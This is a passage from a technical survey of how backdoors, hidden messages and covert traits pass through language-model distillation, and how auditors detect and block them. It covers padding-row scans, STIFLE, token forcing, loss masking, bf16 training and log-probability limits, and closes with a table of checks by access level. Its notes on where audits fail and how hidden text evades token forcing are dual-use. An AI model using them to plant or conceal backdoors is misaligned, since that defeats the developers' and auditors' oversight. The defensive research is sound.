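This edit nearly eliminated the preference for "seven" without disturbing the model's other predictions. Madl has released a tool, distill-lint, that does both the scan and the repair. The repair works best with an untied head, because editing a tied row also changes the word's input embedding.

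Madl found no usable way to remove the preference without identifying the word. Making the output head's directions more equal in strength eventually removed it, but only after perplexity had risen from about 26 to over 40,000, which made the model useless.

An unused row is easier to repair because no word depends on it. The auditor can delete it or replace it with a healthy unused row. Setting it to zero is riskier because its logit would then always be zero, which in the first toy example gave the textless row the same probability as "moon".

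### Why conditional behaviour escapes

The scan flags students that have learned sycophancy, but when Madl edited the rows of the most suspicious tokens, the sycophancy stayed the same. Sycophancy also depends on the user making a claim, which the neutral prompts don't contain, and the student can express sycophancy in many different words.

Madl repeated the audits on a harmless stand-in for a backdoor. The teacher learned to accept permitted requests and to refuse restricted ones unless they contained a secret trigger. The score (maximum 2) measured how much more the trigger increased acceptance of restricted requests than of permitted ones. The teacher scored 2.0, and students trained with the accept and refuse words masked averaged 1.97 in Gemma-3-1B and 1.90 in Qwen2.5-3B. The training prompts included the restrictions and the trigger, so this is weaker evidence of hidden transfer than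 the French backdoor in lists of numbers.

The scan again detected an anomaly but did not find the trigger. Madl then searched for an artificial prompt that would make the student accept restricted requests without the trigger, because finding one unusually easily might reveal the backdoor. But such a prompt was harder to find for the backdoored Gemma student than for clean students, and about as easy to find for a Qwen3.5-0.8B student as for its clean counterparts. Madl tried only this kind of search, so a direct search for the trigger might work better.

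### Looking for a trait nobody has named

Someone who controls the training can look for a hidden trait by comparing several students of the same teacher. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called STIFLE, which trains copies of one base model on different datasets from the teacher and looks for the change that varies least across the copies. The idea is that a hidden trait changes every student in much the same way, while the skills they learn vary with the training data. The invented numbers below show how far three students moved along a trait direction and a skill direction.

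| | Trait direction | Skill direction |
|---|---|---|
| Student A | 0.9 | 3 |
| Student B | 1.0 | 6 |
| Student C | 1.1 | 3 |
| Average | 1.0 | 4 |
| Variance | 0.0067 | 2 |
| Average divided by variance | 150 | 2 |

The average update mostly reflects the skill, but dividing by the variance brings out the trait. In a real model the auditor doesn't know these directions, so STIFLE multiplies the average update $\bar\Delta$ by the inverse of the updates' covariance matrix $S$:

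$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta \rVert}$$

The auditor then increases the student's movement along $\hat u$ and checks which topics start to appear in its output. Removing the movement should remove the trait. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and seven new training tasks, Egan and colleagues recovered animal preferences without being told which animal to look for, and could suppress them with almost no loss of task performance.

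STIFLE returns a direction even when there is no hidden trait, so the auditor has to interpret the result. Its guarantee requires at least two more datasets than there are shared skills, which is hard to meet if many tasks draw on the same abilities. Egan and colleagues tested animal preferences, but a backdoor might violate the assumption that the trait affects every dataset in the same way.

An auditor who has only one suspect model can amplify the difference between it and its base model. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) train a small set of stored internal values to imitate that difference. Placing these values before a prompt exaggerates the model's biases until they become visible in its text.

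### Token forcing

Token forcing searches for text that a model has memorized as a response to a secret trigger. In *Large Language Models as Carriers of Hidden Messages*, Hoscilowicz, Popiolek and colleagues (2025) gave a model only its start marker and one vocabulary entry, then let it continue with the most likely tokens. They repeated this for every entry and looked for continuations with unusually high probabilities. If the entry is the first token of the hidden text, the model may complete the rest without the trigger.

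One study tested six models that other researchers had fingerprinted with secret text. Two of them repeated the fingerprint endlessly when given its first token. The other four also produced the fingerprint with high probabilities, but without this clear warning sign. Ordinary memorized text, such as the opening of a JavaScript function, can have high probabilities too, so an auditor who doesn't know the fingerprint would have to sort through false leads.

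One token-forcing pass through the vocabulary of Llama 2 7B took 1.5 hours on one graphics processor. At that speed, testing only the 243 padding rows of Qwen3.5-9B would take less than a minute, though the auditor would have to enter their ids directly. The test might reveal the effect of an id that acts as a trigger alone, but it would miss a trigger that also needs a particular request. Nobody appears to have used token forcing on padding rows.

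Hoscilowicz and colleagues could not recover the triggers with token forcing. It also failed through an ordinary chat window, where the software marks the end of the user's message and the model begins a new reply instead of continuing the hidden text. Further fine-tuning can hide the text from token forcing by making its first token lead to a different continuation, so finding nothing does not prove that a model has no hidden text.

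### Cutting off unused outputs

Server software can delete padding logits before it computes the probabilities. vLLM's logits processor removes all logits beyond a set vocabulary size, but that size may include the developer's own padding. An answer in the vLLM forum thread *Why does the size of token_ids generated by the large model* confirms that models can still generate ids without a tokenizer entry. To remove the padding of Qwen3.5-9B, an operator should therefore keep the first 248,077 logits rather than the configured 248,320.

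The operator can instead set unwanted logits to minus infinity, which also works for reserved tokens in the middle of the vocabulary. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, those tokens get a probability of exactly zero, and the others get the same probabilities as if the rows did not exist. Either method prevents the model from generating the tokens and the API from revealing their scores. The server's operator can still read the logits before this step, however, and neither method disables a planted input row. The effect on sampling follows from the arithmetic, but there is no known test of either method against a deliberately misused row.

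Distillation needs its own fix, because the logits it uses may never pass through the server's sampling software. If the student is trained to match the teacher's raw logits by squared error, the developer should delete the unused entries from both models' logits before computing the loss. Setting those entries to minus infinity instead would make the loss undefined, because it would subtract one infinity from another. Once the loss leaves out the unused logits, they can't influence the student directly.

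### What ordinary tokens still carry

Masking a token in the loss doesn't stop other tokens from carrying the same preference. Madl masked a published blocklist of 403 offensive terms, 55 of which were single tokens in the model. Five of the masked tokens still became 1,000 to 100,000 times as likely as before.

Training on only the teacher's most likely tokens excludes padding, but it can strengthen transfer through the tokens that remain. Tang and colleagues had Pythia-160M students write their own text and match the probabilities of a teacher that preferred bears at each position. The preference transferred most strongly when the loss used the teacher's top 5 to 30 tokens rather than all 50,304. This may be partly because the loss did not rescale the probabilities it kept. If the top ten tokens have 80% of the teacher's probability, the student minimizes its loss by giving them 100%, making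 each 1.25 times as likely as in the teacher. Removing 43 animal-name tokens from the top-ten loss greatly reduced but did not eliminate the transfer.

Training on sampled tokens excludes any output the teacher never generates, so low padding logits can't reach the student. Signals carried by ordinary tokens can still get through. In Madl's masked-token experiment, one sampled token per position transferred as much as the full probabilities (0.54 versus 0.52). The student in the earlier random-function experiment learned nothing about the function from sampled tokens, but Dubiński and colleagues transferred the French backdoor this way with enough data.

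Shuffling sampled data may not help either. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in a teacher's lists with random ones that occurred equally often, which removed any pattern in their order. In Pythia, the randomized lists still passed on 40 to 92% as much of the preference as the originals did, compared with 5 to 36% in OLMo.

Other defences act on the student's updates. Liu and colleagues tested corridor regularization, which limits the student's movement in the direction of a hidden trait. It cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task. By contrast, gradient projection requires examples of the trait, and liminal training barely helped in the digit network.

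### Training in lower precision

Storing the student's weights in bfloat16 (bf16) during training can block small updates. Around 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If a weight starts at one of these values and every update is 0.00001, the weight rounds back to its starting value each time. Without this rounding, a thousand such updates would change the weight by 0.01, or half its size.

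This cut the mean probability of the masked token from 0.51 to 0.04 in Pythia and from 0.79 to 0.16 in Qwen. Measuring the students in 32-bit precision gave the same result, so they had actually acquired less of the preference. Madl also compared several common training settings.

| Training settings | Pythia | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit throughout | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| bf16 calculations with 32-bit weights | 0.48 | 0.83 |
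| bf16 weights with a 32-bit optimiser | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| bf16 throughout | 0.03 | 0.16 |

Standard mixed-precision training gives no protection because it keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small updates can accumulate. Even training entirely in bf16 barely weakened the transfer of sycophancy. Nobody appears to have tested bf16 training with padding logits.

### Starting from different weights

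A student from another base model should be much less likely to learn through padding, since its output rows don't match the teacher's. The relocation test supports this. A different base also stopped the transfer of letter counting. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron student on a Qwen teacher's answers, it reached 9.5% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for a student of an untrained Qwen. Training the Nemotron model directly on labelled examples raised its accuracy to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

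This defence is unreliable when the student matches probabilities for ordinary tokens. Masked words passed between different base models at full strength. When Tang and colleagues had students write their own text and learn from the teacher's probabilities, the bear preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the pairs, a teacher from a different base passed on more of the preference than a teacher from the student's own base.

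### Limiting access to log-probabilities

A provider that returns only a few of the most likely tokens still exposes the others if customers can add a bias that brings them into the list. The earlier attacks copied output heads this way. If the provider also removes the bias option, outsiders can't read low padding logits or collect the full logits for distillation, but the provider can still read and use all the logits.

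Such a limit also makes auditing harder. An auditor with the published weights can test whether some hidden state could have produced a given token ranking, but short rankings may fit more than one model. Finlayson and colleagues tested one ranking from Olmo 3 8B against the chat version of the same model. The ranking became impossible for the chat version only once it included 2,481 tokens, and finding that point took about 30 minutes. A provider could keep the public API restricted and separately give auditors the full logits, including the padding.

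### What each kind of access allows

In the table, "untried" means that there is no known test of the check against that form of misuse.

| The auditor has | Hidden bits in ordinary words | Altered padding logits | Planted rows and triggers | Traits passed on by distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Decode the text if the code is known or easy to guess | No check | Try suspected triggers | Ask about suspected traits |
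| Full logits | No reliable check known | Look for logits that don't fit the linear pattern of the others (untried) | Look for raised tokens on varied prompts (untried for unused rows) | Scan for raised words, using clean students for comparison |
| Weights | Train probes on hidden states | Recompute the recorded logits (untried) | Compare rows, try token forcing and enter unused ids directly (untried for unused rows) | Amplify the difference from the base model, or repair a raised word's row |
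| Training pipeline | Inspect the fine-tuning data and code (untried) | Remove padding from the distillation loss (untried) | Track which rows change during training (tested on rare words) | Compute coverage for auxiliary logits, or compare several students |
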